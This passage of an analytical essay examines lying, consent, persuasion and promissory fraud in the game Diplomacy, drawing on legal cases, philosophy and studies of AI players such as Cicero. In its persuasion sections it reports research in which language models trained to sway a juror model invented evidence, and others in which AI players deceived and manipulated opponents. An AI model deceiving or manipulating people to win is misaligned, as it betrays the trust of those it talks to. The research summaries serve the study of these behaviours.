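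Sherwood argues that if everyone had tacitly agreed to allow lies, saying so aloud should make no real difference. But if Zach opened by saying, "I may lie to you about discounts and other buyers", Abe would probably stop listening or go elsewhere, which suggests that Abe has not agreed to be lied to. Diplomacy's publisher states openly that lying is part of the game, and people still play and negotiate. Diplomacy players who know the rules have therefore agreed to some lying, whether or not people in business have.

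Players who agree to a game with lies in it consent to lying in general. They can't consent to each lie separately, because a lie that England approved in advance wouldn't work. But consent to a kind of act often covers instances that the person never specifically approved. A footballer who takes the field accepts that opponents will tackle him, and a fair tackle doesn't wrong him even if he would have refused that particular one. In the same way, England's consent to the game covers Germany's lie about Sweden.

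Just as the footballer's consent doesn't extend to a punch, England's consent covers talk about moves and alliances but doesn't obviously cover telling a beginner a false rule or inventing a family emergency to get a deadline moved. Carson's notes describe a similar boundary in business, where people generally condone misstatements of the price a negotiator would accept but not of facts such as the condition of the goods. By that standard, Zach's claim about other buyers is worse than his claim about the discount. Players can also narrow their consent. If England and Germany agreed before the game never to lie to each other, Germany could no longer use the rules to justify a lie.

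Carson himself is stricter. He thinks misstating one's position is usually permissible only if there is good reason to think the other side is doing the same. England ordered the support it promised, so if Germany had no reason to doubt England, Carson's principle would count against Germany's lie. The principle is sensible for a house sale, where the parties may have different ideas of what is normal, but it seems too strict for Diplomacy, where England was equally free to lie and chose not to.

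Consent therefore removes most of England's moral complaint, but it doesn't change what England believed or oblige England to trust Germany next turn.

### The five cases under the rules

If the rules prevented players from making promises, Germany would have broken no promise in any of the five cases and, on Carson's definition, would have told no lie. But players do distinguish a planned stab from a mistyped order, which is a reason to doubt the claim. The claims about belief and consent are more useful for judging the cases.

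When Germany plans the stab from the start, it makes a real promise to England and lies in making it. England believes the message and is deceived. But England had agreed to take that risk, so it can still shake hands afterwards, even if it calls the move treacherous.

Germany's silent move to Denmark is easier to excuse. Outside the game, Germany would owe England a warning. But a player who accepts that others may lie presumably also accepts that they may keep quiet about a change of plan, though England still ends up with a false belief.

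If Germany makes an insincere promise and then keeps it, England has even less to complain about, because it consented to the risk of a lie and the lie did it no harm. Germany still lied, because the rules don't change what it intended when it spoke.

The rules about lying don't apply to the mistyped order, because Germany was sincere throughout. England bears the loss under a different rule, which holds players to the orders they wrote.

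The view looks strongest when the promise is disbelieved, but whether Germany lied depends on why England disbelieved it. On Simpson's account, an insincere statement is a lie if the listener recognises it as an invitation to trust, even if the listener declines. Germany therefore lied if England saw that Germany was inviting its trust and withheld it. If all the players had long since stopped treating such messages as invitations to trust, Germany's "yes" would be closer to a statement between enemies at war, and would not be a lie in Simpson's main sense of the word.

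## What counts as persuasion

Players invite one another's trust because they want something done. England, for example, offers Germany support because it wants the German fleet in Sweden. If Germany had planned to sail to the North Sea and goes to Sweden instead, it is natural to say that England persuaded it. A player can also change a neighbour's orders with a threat or an insincere promise, but people disagree about whether that counts as persuasion.

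### Influence, freedom and reasons

The broadest definition counts any successful influence as persuasion. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, use "persuasion" for every form of influence aimed at changing someone's beliefs or behaviour. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) treats a significant shift in opinion as successful "persuasion and manipulation", without separating the two. By this standard, threats and promises, whether sincere or not, are persuasion if they work.

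Such a definition makes persuasion easy to measure but ignores how the speaker achieved it. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to act as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. They rewarded the models almost entirely for raising a juror model's estimate of the probability of guilt. Against a sceptical juror, training increased the average rise from 0.49 to 0.86 for one model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for another. But the number of claims the prosecutors invented also grew, from about one per trial to more than six, and the researchers had told the juror that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true. Judged only by the juror's beliefs, the training succeeded. The researchers needed a separate list of unacceptable strategies, which includes false promises and threats, to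 record what had gone wrong.

In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, McKenna (2025) adopts a narrower definition from the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe, who defines persuasion as "a successful intentional effort at influencing another's mental state through communication" when the other person has "some measure of freedom". A speaker who changes someone's mind by accident hasn't persuaded them, and neither has one who moves them away from the intended view.

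O'Keefe based this definition on what clear cases have in common, so it leaves some cases open. In *What is Persuasion?*, Worthington gives the example of a student who threatens to evict her roommate unless the roommate lends her a textbook. She considers this borderline because it isn't obvious how free the roommate is. "Go to Sweden or I'll attack Denmark" is probably persuasion in O'Keefe's sense, since Germany can refuse and fight. This would be less clear if refusing meant losing the game.

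O'Keefe's definition of persuasion doesn't mention honesty, and a listener is free to reject an insincere promise, so one that succeeds seems to count as persuasion. McKenna disagrees because he takes the freedom condition to exclude manipulation, in which the speaker gets around the listener's freedom, for example by trickery.

A third definition requires the speaker to influence the listener by giving reasons. McKenna quotes a version by Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas, who say that a speaker *rationally* persuades a listener only if the listener adopts an attitude because of reasons the speaker gave, and the speaker intended this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that the arguments must be honest. England's offer meets this standard if England means it. England points out a reason Germany already had, that a fleet in Sweden would help against Russia, and gives Germany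 a new one by promising support.

A threat also gives the listener a reason, so this definition doesn't clearly exclude threats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) quotes the philosopher Joseph Raz's distinction between coercion, which interferes with a person's options, and manipulation, which "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". A sincere promise of support improves one of Germany's options, and a credible threat makes one worse. An insincere promise leaves Germany's options unchanged but makes Germany misjudge them.

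An insincere promise is a clear case of manipulation, at least for philosophers who think of manipulation as trickery. Claudia Mills, for instance, says that manipulators offer bad reasons disguised as good ones. Other philosophers define manipulation as hidden influence, or as pressure that falls short of coercion. No single account fits everything people call manipulation. Emotional blackmail needn't involve a trick, and nagging isn't hidden. A player who sends Germany ten messages a turn about Sweden, for example, may be manipulating it openly.

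Researchers also disagree about how manipulation relates to persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues treat manipulation as a harmful subset of persuasion, and deception as a special case of manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) says only that manipulation and persuasion overlap. The disagreement is largely about words, since everyone involved distinguishes honest argument from trickery.

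### Choosing what to reveal

Economists often use "persuasion" in a technical sense that comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). In the paper's example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict as often as possible, while the judge wants to convict only the guilty. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses what kind of investigation to run but must report the full result honestly.

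Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. An investigation that always revealed the truth would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor does best with one that always gives the result "guilty" for guilty defendants and also gives it for three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, it then points to all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. A defendant with a "guilty" result is therefore guilty with probability

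0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.5.

At a 50% probability of guilt, the judge is indifferent, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she then does what the prosecutor prefers. Without lying, the prosecutor gets her to convict 60% of defendants, even though she knows that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

Promises and threats are not persuasion in this sense, because in the model the sender cannot change what the receiver gains or loses from each action. The sender also cannot distort or conceal the result, which rules out insincere promises. The table shows how the definitions classify a message that changes the listener's orders.

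| Definition of persuasion | Sincere promise | Threat | Insincere promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any successful influence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| O'Keefe | Yes | Yes, if the listener can still refuse | Yes as worded, no as McKenna reads it |
| Influence by honest reasons | Yes | Disputed | No |
| Kamenica and Gentzkow | No | No | No |

The economists' model describes one way of persuading people, and it does not rule out other kinds of persuasion between Diplomacy players. Its main lesson for the game is that a speaker can sometimes honestly persuade a fully rational listener even when their interests are opposed, provided the speaker can commit in advance to a way of reporting. *Information Bargaining* (2025) identifies this assumption as the difference between the model and cheap talk. In Diplomacy, Germany could offer to forward England everything Russia writes, but England would have to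 trust Germany to leave nothing out. A reputation can partly replace the missing commitment. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) reports that in earlier models, senders who use cheap talk but have a reputation to protect can, under some conditions, do about as well as senders who can commit.

### A test based on orders

None of these definitions tells an observer with a log of messages and orders whether England persuaded Germany. Wongkamjan and colleagues propose a test that does. Write *I* for the listener's initial intent, *a* for an action that the speaker suggests to the listener, and *F* for the listener's final orders. Then

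Per(*I*, *a*, *F*) = 1 if *a* ∈ *F* and *a* ∉ *I*, and 0 otherwise.

When Germany switches from the North Sea to Sweden at England's suggestion, the move is in its final orders but not in its initial intent, so the score is 1. If Germany had planned to go to Sweden all along, the score would be 0, because England gets no credit for a move Germany already intended to make.

It also gives England no credit for persuading Germany to keep a plan. Suppose Germany starts the turn intending to go to Sweden, France nearly persuades it to go to Denmark, and England persuades it to stick with Sweden. England has changed the outcome but scores 0 because Sweden was in the initial plan. England also scores 0 if Germany plans to attack Norway, England suggests Sweden, and Germany drops the attack but goes to Denmark. If England convinces Germany that Russia is dangerous without affecting that turn's orders,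 it has persuaded Germany in O'Keefe's sense but not by this test.

The opposite error is giving England credit for a change it didn't cause. France may have suggested Sweden too, with a better argument, in which case both score 1. Or Germany may have changed its mind after looking at the map again. Mitchell and Douglas require the listener to act on the speaker's reasons, partly to exclude cases like this. McKenna's example is someone who hears arguments for higher taxes, does some research and is convinced by different arguments. England also scores 1 if Germany ignores it, still means to go to the North Sea and enters Sweden because of a typing error.

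### What a control condition would need

These errors arise because the test compares Germany's orders before and after the talks. It should compare Germany's final orders with what Germany would have ordered if England had not made the suggestion. Nobody can observe that alternative for a single turn, but an experiment could estimate the average effect of suggestions by having the game's software withhold some at random, with the players' agreement. Listeners would still receive everyone else's messages and have the same time to think whether or not the suggestion reached them, so third parties and second thoughts would affect both groups equally. If 21% of listeners who received a suggestion switched to the suggested move, and 15% of those whose suggestion was withheld switched to it too (invented figures), the suggestions would account for only six of the 21 percentage points.

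Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in total. Some participants discussed a question of public policy, finance or health with the model, which had instructions to argue for one side. Participants in the control condition read information cards that also favoured one side. The comparison therefore measures the effect of a conversation relative to one-sided reading, and a comparison with no information at all might have given a different result. The researchers also counted how often the model used manipulative tactics, but this did not consistently predict how often it changed people's beliefs or behaviour, so evidence that a message worked does not by itself show how it worked.

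Controls are easier with programs, because researchers can replay the same moment many times. Duffy and colleagues set up a Diplomacy position in which every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy. They told the model playing Turkey which method to use to improve these relationships, and ran each method 20 times. Lying and sincere apology worked much better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness. The position was always the same, so it can't explain the difference, but the result may be peculiar to Mistral-Small, which played all six other powers. Researchers could test England's influence the same way, by replaying Germany's turn many times with England's message and many times without it.

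### How often suggestions worked

Wongkamjan and colleagues had no such control in their 24 games between people and Cicero, so their success rates measure how often a listener switched to a suggested move, whatever the cause. People and Cicero each tried to persuade someone in about 8% of their messages. The table shows how often these attempts succeeded.

| Speaker | Human listener | Cicero as listener |
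|---|---|---|
| Human | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Cicero | 10.9% | 7.0% |

People's attempts to persuade human listeners succeeded about twice as often as Cicero's. Wongkamjan and colleagues plausibly conclude that people are more persuasive, but there are other possible explanations. The players knew they were facing a program and may have discounted its advice. People may also have suggested moves their listeners were already considering, in which case more of their "successes" would have happened anyway.

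When Cicero was the listener, it made little difference who was speaking. *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (Lee, 2024) quotes Jonathan May, one of the researchers, as saying that Cicero "doesn't significantly react to what other players are saying". This may not be a weakness, since a player whose first plan is good has less reason to change it. But it means a low success rate can reflect the listener as much as the speaker.

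*Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026) found a more extreme version of this in 1,049 games in which one AI agent asked another for money. Which agent held the money explained about half the variation in the amount transferred, while which agent asked for it explained about 2%. Without the most extreme agents, the figures were 22% and 4%. Rewriting the appeals made no meaningful difference. However, one side's gain in those games was the other's loss, and the agents asking for money were not allowed to deceive. In Diplomacy, a player can offer a deal that benefits both sides or pretend to offer one.

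The software that detected persuasion was fairly accurate. In a check of about 4,800 messages, its precision was 0.81 and its recall 0.72, so about a fifth of the cases it flagged were wrong and it missed more than a quarter of the real ones. Its precision was much higher than the researchers achieved for broken commitments. But the software looked back only one message, so it could miss a plan that two players worked out over a long conversation, as people often do when negotiating. The true rates of persuasion may therefore be higher.

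### Whether talk helped Cicero win

Changing another player's orders is useful only if it improves the speaker's position. Wongkamjan and colleagues used 180 games to test whether messaging improved Cicero's position. In each game, copies of Cicero played all seven powers, but only three, chosen at random, could send messages.

The three talkers could use full natural language in 60 games. In another 60, only messages about moves got through. In the last 60, the software sent random messages from old games, matched by year and by the sending and receiving powers. The researchers then estimated how much the kind of communication and the choice of power affected a player's final number of supply centres.

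Messages about moves were the most effective kind of communication, adding 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages. The true effect could have been zero (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 0.9). Playing France instead of Russia, the median power, added 2.8 centres (2.0 to 3.6), about 14 times as much.

This is good evidence that Cicero gained little from the *content* of its messages when it played against itself. The comparison was with random messages, so it doesn't show that talking is no better than silence. It is also weak evidence about games with people, who followed suggestions more often than Cicero did. Some persuasion may still have taken place, since a player can persuade a neighbour to make a move that gains neither of them a supply centre.

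Duffy and colleagues found weak evidence that talk can matter more for other programs. In games without messages, OpenAI's o3 outscored Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, by 3.1 points on a scale that combines survival, supply centres and early victory. With messages, its lead was only 0.65 points and could easily have been due to chance. They suggest that o3 was reluctant to take territory from its allies and, if so, negotiating made it less successful. But they report no test of whether the two leads really differed, and with 20 games per model in the version with messages, the difference between them may be due to chance.

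### Persuading with an insincere promise

Suppose England plans to use one of its fleets to guard Norway. Germany writes, "I'm going to Sweden, so you can send your other fleet against Russia." England believes Germany and sends the fleet away, and Germany attacks Norway as it had always intended. The persuasion test gives 1 because England's final orders contain a move that Germany suggested and England had not planned. The test for a broken commitment also gives 1 because Germany's orders don't contain the move it promised. The same message can score 1 on both tests, since persuasion depends on the listener's orders and a broken commitment depends on the speaker's.

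Germany has both persuaded and deceived England. It persuaded England because its message affected England's decision, and it deceived England because the message did this by creating a false belief. In ordinary speech, someone can say without contradiction, "He persuaded me to lend him the money by lying about his job." People who want to reserve "persuade" for honest influence can say that Germany did not *rationally* persuade England. That is a fair criticism of Germany's method, but it doesn't make England's response irrational. McKenna points out that the kind of persuasion a speaker attempts is a separate question from whether the listener's change of mind is rational. If most players keep such promises, England had good reason to believe this one.

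If Germany decides not to attack and keeps its promise, it has still persuaded England to move the fleet and deceived England about what it was planning when it made the promise. If England never believes the promise, Germany has neither persuaded nor deceived it. This is true even if England sends the fleet against Russia for its own reasons, although the case would then pass the test for persuasion by Germany.

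## Telling an insincere promise from a change of mind

If Germany promises to go to Sweden but attacks Norway, it may have planned the attack when it made the promise or decided on it afterwards. England sees the same message and the same order either way. Courts have long faced this problem, because people who lose money on a broken promise often claim that the other side never meant to keep it. Lawyers call making a promise with no intention of keeping it *promissory fraud*.

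### Intention as a fact

An early case is *Edgington v Fitzmaurice*, which the English Court of Appeal decided in 1885. A company's directors issued a circular inviting people to lend the company money. They said the loans would pay for work on its buildings, for horses and vans, and for developing the supply of fish, but they wanted the money to pay pressing debts. Edgington lent some, made a loss and sued for deceit.

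The directors argued that they had only stated an intention and weren't liable for failing to carry it out. All three judges disagreed. Lord Justice Bowen said that what a man has in mind is "as much a fact as the state of his digestion". An intention is hard to prove, but someone who misreports it has misstated a fact. He added that suggesting possible uses for the money would not have been enough to support a claim of deceit. By that standard, Germany would risk little by telling England that Sweden was one of its options.

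The judges inferred the directors' intention mainly from what the directors knew when they issued the circular. All of them had attended board meetings where the company's finances were discussed. The company owed £5,000 to its bankers, another £5,000 on a mortgage that the circular didn't mention, and large sums to tradesmen. The directors also made damaging admissions under cross-examination. Lord Justice Cotton accepted that they had lent the company their own money and believed it would do well, but their optimism didn't excuse misstating what the loan was for.

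Edgington had also wrongly assumed that the company's property would secure his loan, and he admitted that he wouldn't have lent the money otherwise. The court still held the directors liable, because their false statement had contributed to his decision. Germany's promise could likewise have misled England even if England had other reasons for supporting the move.

### What a broken promise proves

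Even a deliberate breach doesn't prove that the promise was insincere. In *United States ex rel. O'Donnell v. Countrywide Home Loans* (2016, summarised by the legal site Justia), the American government accused mortgage lenders of fraud for selling poor-quality mortgages to government-sponsored entities. The appeals court did not find adequate evidence that the lenders intended to cheat when they made their contractual promises. The law firm Simpson Thacher, in *Second Circuit* (2016), quotes the court's rule that "evidence of a subsequent, willful breach cannot sustain the claim".

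The law professors Ian Ayres and Gregory Klass explain in *Promissory Fraud Without Breach* (2004) that this rule exists because a person who meant to perform may have changed their mind. They developed their account in a book, *Insincere Promises* (2005), and turned its recommendations into draft legal rules in *New Rules for Promissory Fraud* (2006). Under those rules, a broken promise is evidence of what the speaker intended but is never conclusive.

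A broken promise is a reason to suspect insincerity, but it doesn't prove it, as some invented figures show. Suppose players make 10 of every 100 promises insincerely and break 9 of those 10. They make the other 90 sincerely, but change their minds about 9 and break those too. Before the players reveal their orders, there is a 10% chance that a promise was insincere. If the speaker breaks it, the chance rises to 9 in 18, or 50%. England would have good reason to be suspicious, but if it called every player who broke a promise a liar, it would be wrong half the time.

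Ayres and Klass list other evidence that someone never meant to keep a promise. The person may have broken it soon after making it, when nothing had changed. They may have made no preparations to keep it, or known all along that they couldn't. They may have told other lies that fit a scheme, or broken similar promises without an excuse. But if they believed when they promised that keeping the promise was in their interest, they probably intended to keep it.

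In Diplomacy, the time between a promise and an order is always short, so a quick reversal is weak evidence that the promise was insincere. Checking whether anything changed in that time is more useful. The board stays the same until the players reveal their orders, but new messages may arrive. If France threatened Germany after Germany made its promise to England, Germany's move to Denmark looks like a reaction to the threat. If Germany had told Russia before making the promise that it would attack Norway, that would be strong evidence of a planned betrayal.

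Ayres and Klass warn that the same conduct can suggest either sincerity or insincerity. Someone who performs part of a contract may be acting in good faith or misleading the other side to delay a lawsuit. A Diplomacy player who has kept three agreements in a row may be a loyal ally, or may be waiting for a better moment to attack, as the Learned Deviator did.

### What the speaker claims to intend

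Courts generally assume that anyone who makes a promise is also claiming that they intend to keep it, which is close to Searle's sincerity condition. Ayres and Klass would make this only the default reading, which a speaker could disclaim or local custom could clearly rule out. Under their approach, every promise would still imply at least that the speaker isn't already planning to break it.

Ayres and Klass would allow a claim of fraud against a player who makes an ordinary promise without having decided whether to keep it. They would reserve the crime of false promise for people who already intend not to perform.

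Calhamer's players who agree with everyone would therefore be insincere, but less seriously than a Germany that had already decided to attack. If everyone at the table understood "yes" to mean "perhaps", the undecided players would no longer mislead anyone, but Germany still would, because even "perhaps" implies that it hasn't ruled Sweden out.

An example in Ayres and Klass's earlier article shows that a person can commit this kind of fraud without breaking any promise. Leona signs a contract that gives her a year to buy Donald's land for $100,000 and requires her to pay him $5,000 if she doesn't. She has already decided not to buy, and only wants to stop him selling to a competitor who plans to build a shopping mall. At the end of the year she pays the $5,000, as agreed. Donald has still lost something, because he set a low price for the option believing that she might buy.

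Such cases are unusual because a listener whose partner keeps an insincere promise normally has no loss to sue over. England wouldn't have one either if Germany went to Sweden after all. But criminal law doesn't always require a loss. Ayres and Klass cite a 1980 fraud case in which an American appeals court held that not having broken the contract yet was no defence.

Sincere promises usually have unspoken conditions too. Ayres and Klass would allow a condition if the speaker has no special reason to expect it to matter and it isn't especially important to the deal. They are more tolerant of a speaker who would back out if costs rose than of one who would back out for a better offer. Germany could sincerely promise to go to Sweden while prepared to defend Denmark against an unexpected French attack. But it couldn't sincerely make that promise while hiding the condition "unless Norway is open",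 because an attack on Norway is what England is worried about. Liberman's view that a promise expresses a resolution gives much the same result.

Their most radical proposal is to treat a promise as also claiming that the speaker is at least 50% likely to keep it, unless there is evidence to the contrary. They argue that listeners care about a speaker's intention because it helps them predict what the speaker will do. Suppose Germany promises to go to Sweden and sincerely intends to, but has abandoned eight of its last ten plans. Under this proposal, Germany would have misrepresented its reliability, but this would be fraud only if it knew it was doing so or recklessly ignored the possibility.

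A definition of insincerity should keep honesty separate from reliability, even though England would certainly want to know about those ten plans. The difference affects how to treat an ally, because one who means every promise but keeps few of them needs reminders, and one who plans to break promises needs to be watched.

### Silence after a change of mind

Even if Germany was sincere when it promised, it may still deceive England by saying nothing when its plans change. English courts have often required people to correct statements that have become untrue. In *Traill v Baring* (1864), Lord Justice Turner called it an "imperative duty" to tell the other party when circumstances have changed.

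The best-known illustration is *With v O'Flanagan* (1936), a case about the sale of a medical practice. According to Oxford University Press's *Chapter 9 Interactive key cases*, the seller said in January 1934 that the practice brought in £2,000 a year. The seller then fell ill, and the practice had declined by the time the parties signed the contract in May. The court treated the January statement as continuing until the signing. Once the seller knew it had become false, failing to correct it was a misrepresentation.

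The House of Lords applied similar reasoning to a change of mind in *Director of Public Prosecutions v Ray* (1973). Ray ordered a restaurant meal intending to pay, but decided after eating it not to. He stayed in his seat until the waiter had left the room, then ran. The majority held that by ordering the meal he had represented that he intended to pay, and that he continued to represent this while he sat there. Lord Reid dissented because he thought Ray had only waited for a chance to escape, and "deception, to my mind, implies something positive".

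The Court of Appeal followed the majority's approach in *R v Rai* (1999). A man had obtained a grant to help his mother live in her house, but she died before it took effect. He told no one that the grant might no longer be appropriate, and the court held that his silence could amount to deception.

These decisions seem to conflict with the American rule that a later breach isn't fraud. Timing explains much of the difference. The buyers of the medical practice hadn't yet signed, and the waiter hadn't yet left Ray alone, so they were still deciding what to do based on what they had been led to believe. Once both sides have signed a contract, they have usually made their main decision, and contract law provides a remedy if one later fails to perform. This explanation is imperfect because people go on relying on a contract after they sign it, and the cases come from different countries and branches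 of law.

England is in the same position as the buyers in *With v O'Flanagan* until it can no longer change its orders. If Germany decides on Denmark while the players are still talking, it knows that England is about to use a unit's turn on a move that won't happen, and it could prevent this with one message. If Germany changes its mind only after the talks have ended, it can't warn England, so its silence isn't deceptive. Germany also has an excuse if it has forgotten the promise, because the duty in that case applied only once the seller knew that the statement had become false.

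Lord Reid would presumably require Germany to do something more, such as tell a new lie by answering "yes" when England asks whether the plan still stands. But England asked for the promise because it needed to know what Germany would do when the orders went in, and Germany knows that England is still relying on that promise. Germany's silence is therefore deception, even though the promise was sincere. Players may have agreed to tolerate such silences as part of the game, but that affects only whether England has a moral complaint.

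### Asking the players

Courts rarely get an honest account of what a speaker was thinking, but researchers studying the game Diplomacy can ask players for one at the time. In *It Takes Two to Lie*, Peskov, Cheng and colleagues (2020) had the players in twelve games mark their own messages as lies or truths, while receivers marked the messages they suspected were lies. They gave the players a definition of lying close to the usual one.

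In one exchange from these games, which Wongkamjan and colleagues reprint, Russia told Turkey that it would move from Ukraine to Galicia and asked for support. Russia marked this message as a lie. Turkey replied that it didn't mind supporting the move and marked its reply as true. An observer who saw only the messages could not have told that the two players differed in sincerity.

Senders marked 842 of the 17,289 messages, or about 5%, as lies. Wongkamjan and colleagues later sorted these lies by keyword and found that 286 mentioned moves or other orders. They classed another 27, which contained words such as "sorry" or "busy", as false excuses. In one of these, a player apologised for an order, claiming to have entered it earlier and forgotten to change it. The player marked the apology as a lie, so England has reason to be wary if Germany says it mistyped an order.

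If everyone marked their messages accurately, the marks would separate most of the five variants of the running example.

| Case | Germany marks its promise | England marks the promise | Germany's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned stab | Lie | True | Norway |
| Silent change of mind | True | True | Denmark |
| Insincere promise that is kept | Lie | True | Sweden |
| Mistyped order | True | True | Norway |
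| Disbelieved promise | Lie | Lie | Norway |

The marks still wouldn't distinguish a change of mind from a typing error, because in both cases Germany marks its promise as true and then orders something else. The destinations differ in this example, but a Germany that changed its mind could also have chosen Norway.

### Lies that receivers missed

Wongkamjan and colleagues collected the same kinds of marks in their 24 games between people and Cicero. They defined a lie more loosely, to include lies about other players, hedging about alliances and anything else a player felt was deceptive. Senders could also mark a message as neutral.

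People marked 318 of their 7,395 messages as lies, 273 of them to the program Cicero and 45 to other people. Wongkamjan and colleagues report these as 3.7% and 0.6% of all the messages people sent, which exaggerates the gap because people wrote to Cicero more than twice as often as to each other. Lies made up about 5.3% of people's messages to Cicero and 2.0% of their messages to each other. People still lied to Cicero at a higher rate, although they had to guess which powers it was playing.

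Receivers caught only five of the 45 lies that other people told them. They marked 162 of the 2,276 messages from other people (7.1%) as suspicious. Marking the same share at random would have caught about three of the lies, so the receivers did little better than chance.

This is good evidence that players can't reliably recognise lies in a fast game, but it doesn't show that the other 40 lies all deceived someone. A receiver may have doubted a message without being sure enough to mark it, or may have ignored it when writing orders.

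Recipients suspected 157 messages that the senders had not marked as lies, but some of these suspicions may have been justified. Suppose Germany makes England a promise, intends to keep it, and marks it as true. England suspects the promise because it thinks Germany will give in to temptation, and Germany does. England's suspicion then counts as wrong, even though England correctly predicted what Germany would do.

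### Where the experts disagreed

Wongkamjan and colleagues also had Diplomacy experts judge samples of the messages. They compared the experts' judgments with the senders' marks, the receivers' suspicions, and the results of the software that detects broken commitments.

| Compared with the experts | Messages | Both found a lie | Only the players or software did | Only the experts did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
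| Senders' own marks | 1,611 | 3 | 72 | 13 |
| Receivers' suspicions | 1,868 | 5 | 284 | 7 |
| Broken-commitment software | 4,792 | 20 | 19 | 8 |

The experts confirmed only 3 of the 75 lies that senders had declared. Wongkamjan and colleagues take this as a sign that players' marks aren't always correct. Some marks are surely wrong, since players had ten minutes a turn to negotiate with up to six others and mark every message. But players have little reason to confess to lies they didn't tell, and they know things about their own plans that an expert doesn't. If a player falsely professes friendship or lies about what a third player said, the orders may not reveal it.

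That can't easily explain all 72 disagreements. In the earlier twelve games, about a third of the lies mentioned moves. If the proportion was similar here, about 25 of the 75 did, and the experts could have checked many of those against the orders. Some may have been insincere promises that the player kept. Others may have been lies about another player's moves, or careless marks. The totals don't show how many of each.

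The experts also found 13 lies among the 1,536 messages that senders had not marked as lies. The natural explanation is a change of mind, and Wongkamjan and colleagues give examples of players who were honest at first and broke their word later. On the usual definition, those players were right to mark their messages as true, and an expert who calls the messages lies is judging them by what happened afterwards. But a sender who did lie could also have left the message unmarked out of embarrassment or carelessness.

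The software agreed with the experts more often. The experts considered 20 of the 39 messages it flagged to be lies, a precision of 0.51. They identified 28 lies in total, so its recall was 0.71. With so few cases, the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to two thirds.

Many of its false alarms came from misread messages. For example, when a player answers a proposal with just "Sure", the parser sometimes outputs a move the player never agreed to. As with persuasion, it also misses agreements that take several messages to reach. In one game, Germany and France agreed to keep their units away from their shared border, and Germany then moved into the Ruhr.

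Better software would fix these errors, but it still wouldn't detect insincerity. The test measured the software's agreement with experts, who couldn't see the senders' intentions either. The results for all 24 games suggest that broken commitments and self-declared lies are quite different. People declared lies to Cicero more than twice as often as to each other, but the software found broken commitments in 1.2% of their messages to Cicero and 1.5% of their messages to people. The difference between those rates could easily be due to chance.

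### France's promise about Burgundy

France's promise to keep Burgundy clear, which the software flagged as broken, shows how hard it can be to judge a single case. Germany asked France, "can we keep Burgundy clear?" Burgundy borders home centres of both countries, so a unit there threatens one side or the other. France replied, "Yes, we can do that", and asked whether Germany was moving to Helgoland. France marked its reply as true and then moved into Burgundy.

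The simplest explanation is that France meant what it said and changed its mind. In that case, its promise was sincere, and it deceived Germany only if it could have sent a warning and chose not to. But France may have been planning the move all along and marked the message wrongly. It may also have thought that the agreement depended on Germany's answer about Helgoland, or it may have entered the wrong order.

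The plan that France entered before the talks could help decide between these explanations. If the plan did not include the move to Burgundy, a later change of mind is quite believable. If it did, France would have had to drop the move when it made the promise and then take it up again before submitting its orders. That is possible, but France more likely never gave up the plan.

In another exchange, Germany told England that it would try to move to the English Channel, which might help England "hold London". England replied that it was holding London and marked this as true, but then moved its army from London to Edinburgh. Wongkamjan and colleagues count this as a broken commitment, because in Diplomacy "hold" means ordering a unit to stay where it is. But Germany seems to have used the word in its everyday sense, to keep possession, and a power keeps a supply centre after its army leaves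 unless another power takes it. If England also meant the word in that sense, it may not have lied, changed its mind or broken a promise.

Researchers could settle more of these cases by also asking players, when they submit their orders, whether they still intend to keep each promise they made that turn. France would answer no if it had changed its mind and yes if it had entered the wrong order. Asking while players could still send messages would also show which of them knew they were about to break a promise and decided to say nothing.

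## What a statement of alliance commits a player to

England's message about London was ambiguous, but it named a province. Allies often write messages like "I'm with you" or "it would be great if we team up", which specify neither a province nor an end date. If the speaker attacks three turns later, the victim will call it a betrayal, but it is hard to say which promise the speaker broke.

Players seldom spell out an order in full. The 8,878 utterances that annotators marked up for Wongkamjan and colleagues divide as follows.

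| Content of the utterance | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No move | 4,412 | 50% |
| A move with something missing, such as the unit's type, place or country | 3,306 | 37% |
| A fully specified move | 598 | 7% |
| Agreement, without saying to what | 562 | 6% |

A commitment can omit a detail without being vague. "Just bumping Bulgaria from Romania" leaves out whose unit is moving, but anyone can find that out by looking at the map. "I'm with you" is vague because players can't tell from the map what it requires.

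The annotators' notation has a term for allying with someone, so it can record that two players agreed to work together. But the test for broken commitments compares only moves. Wongkamjan and colleagues say that people often lie about relationships, and that to train a program to track relationships, they would first need players to report on them during games.

### Kinds of alliance statement

The table sorts alliance statements by what they say. The non-aggression example is invented, and the others come from real games.

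| Kind | Example | What would break it | Can a test that compares moves detect this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific move | "I'm moving Sweden to Norway" | Any other order for that unit | Yes |
| Demilitarised zone | "Can we keep Burgundy clear?" "Yes" | Moving into the zone | Yes, if someone lists the provinces |
| Non-aggression | "I won't attack you" | An attack, or support for someone else's attack | Only with a list of hostile orders |
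| General loyalty | "I'm with you" | An attack; beyond that, unclear | No |
| Conditional offer | "I can move on Picardy, but only if you move on Belgium" | Not acting when the condition is met | Only if it records the condition |
| Bare agreement | "Sure" | Depends on the message it answers | Only if it reads that message correctly |

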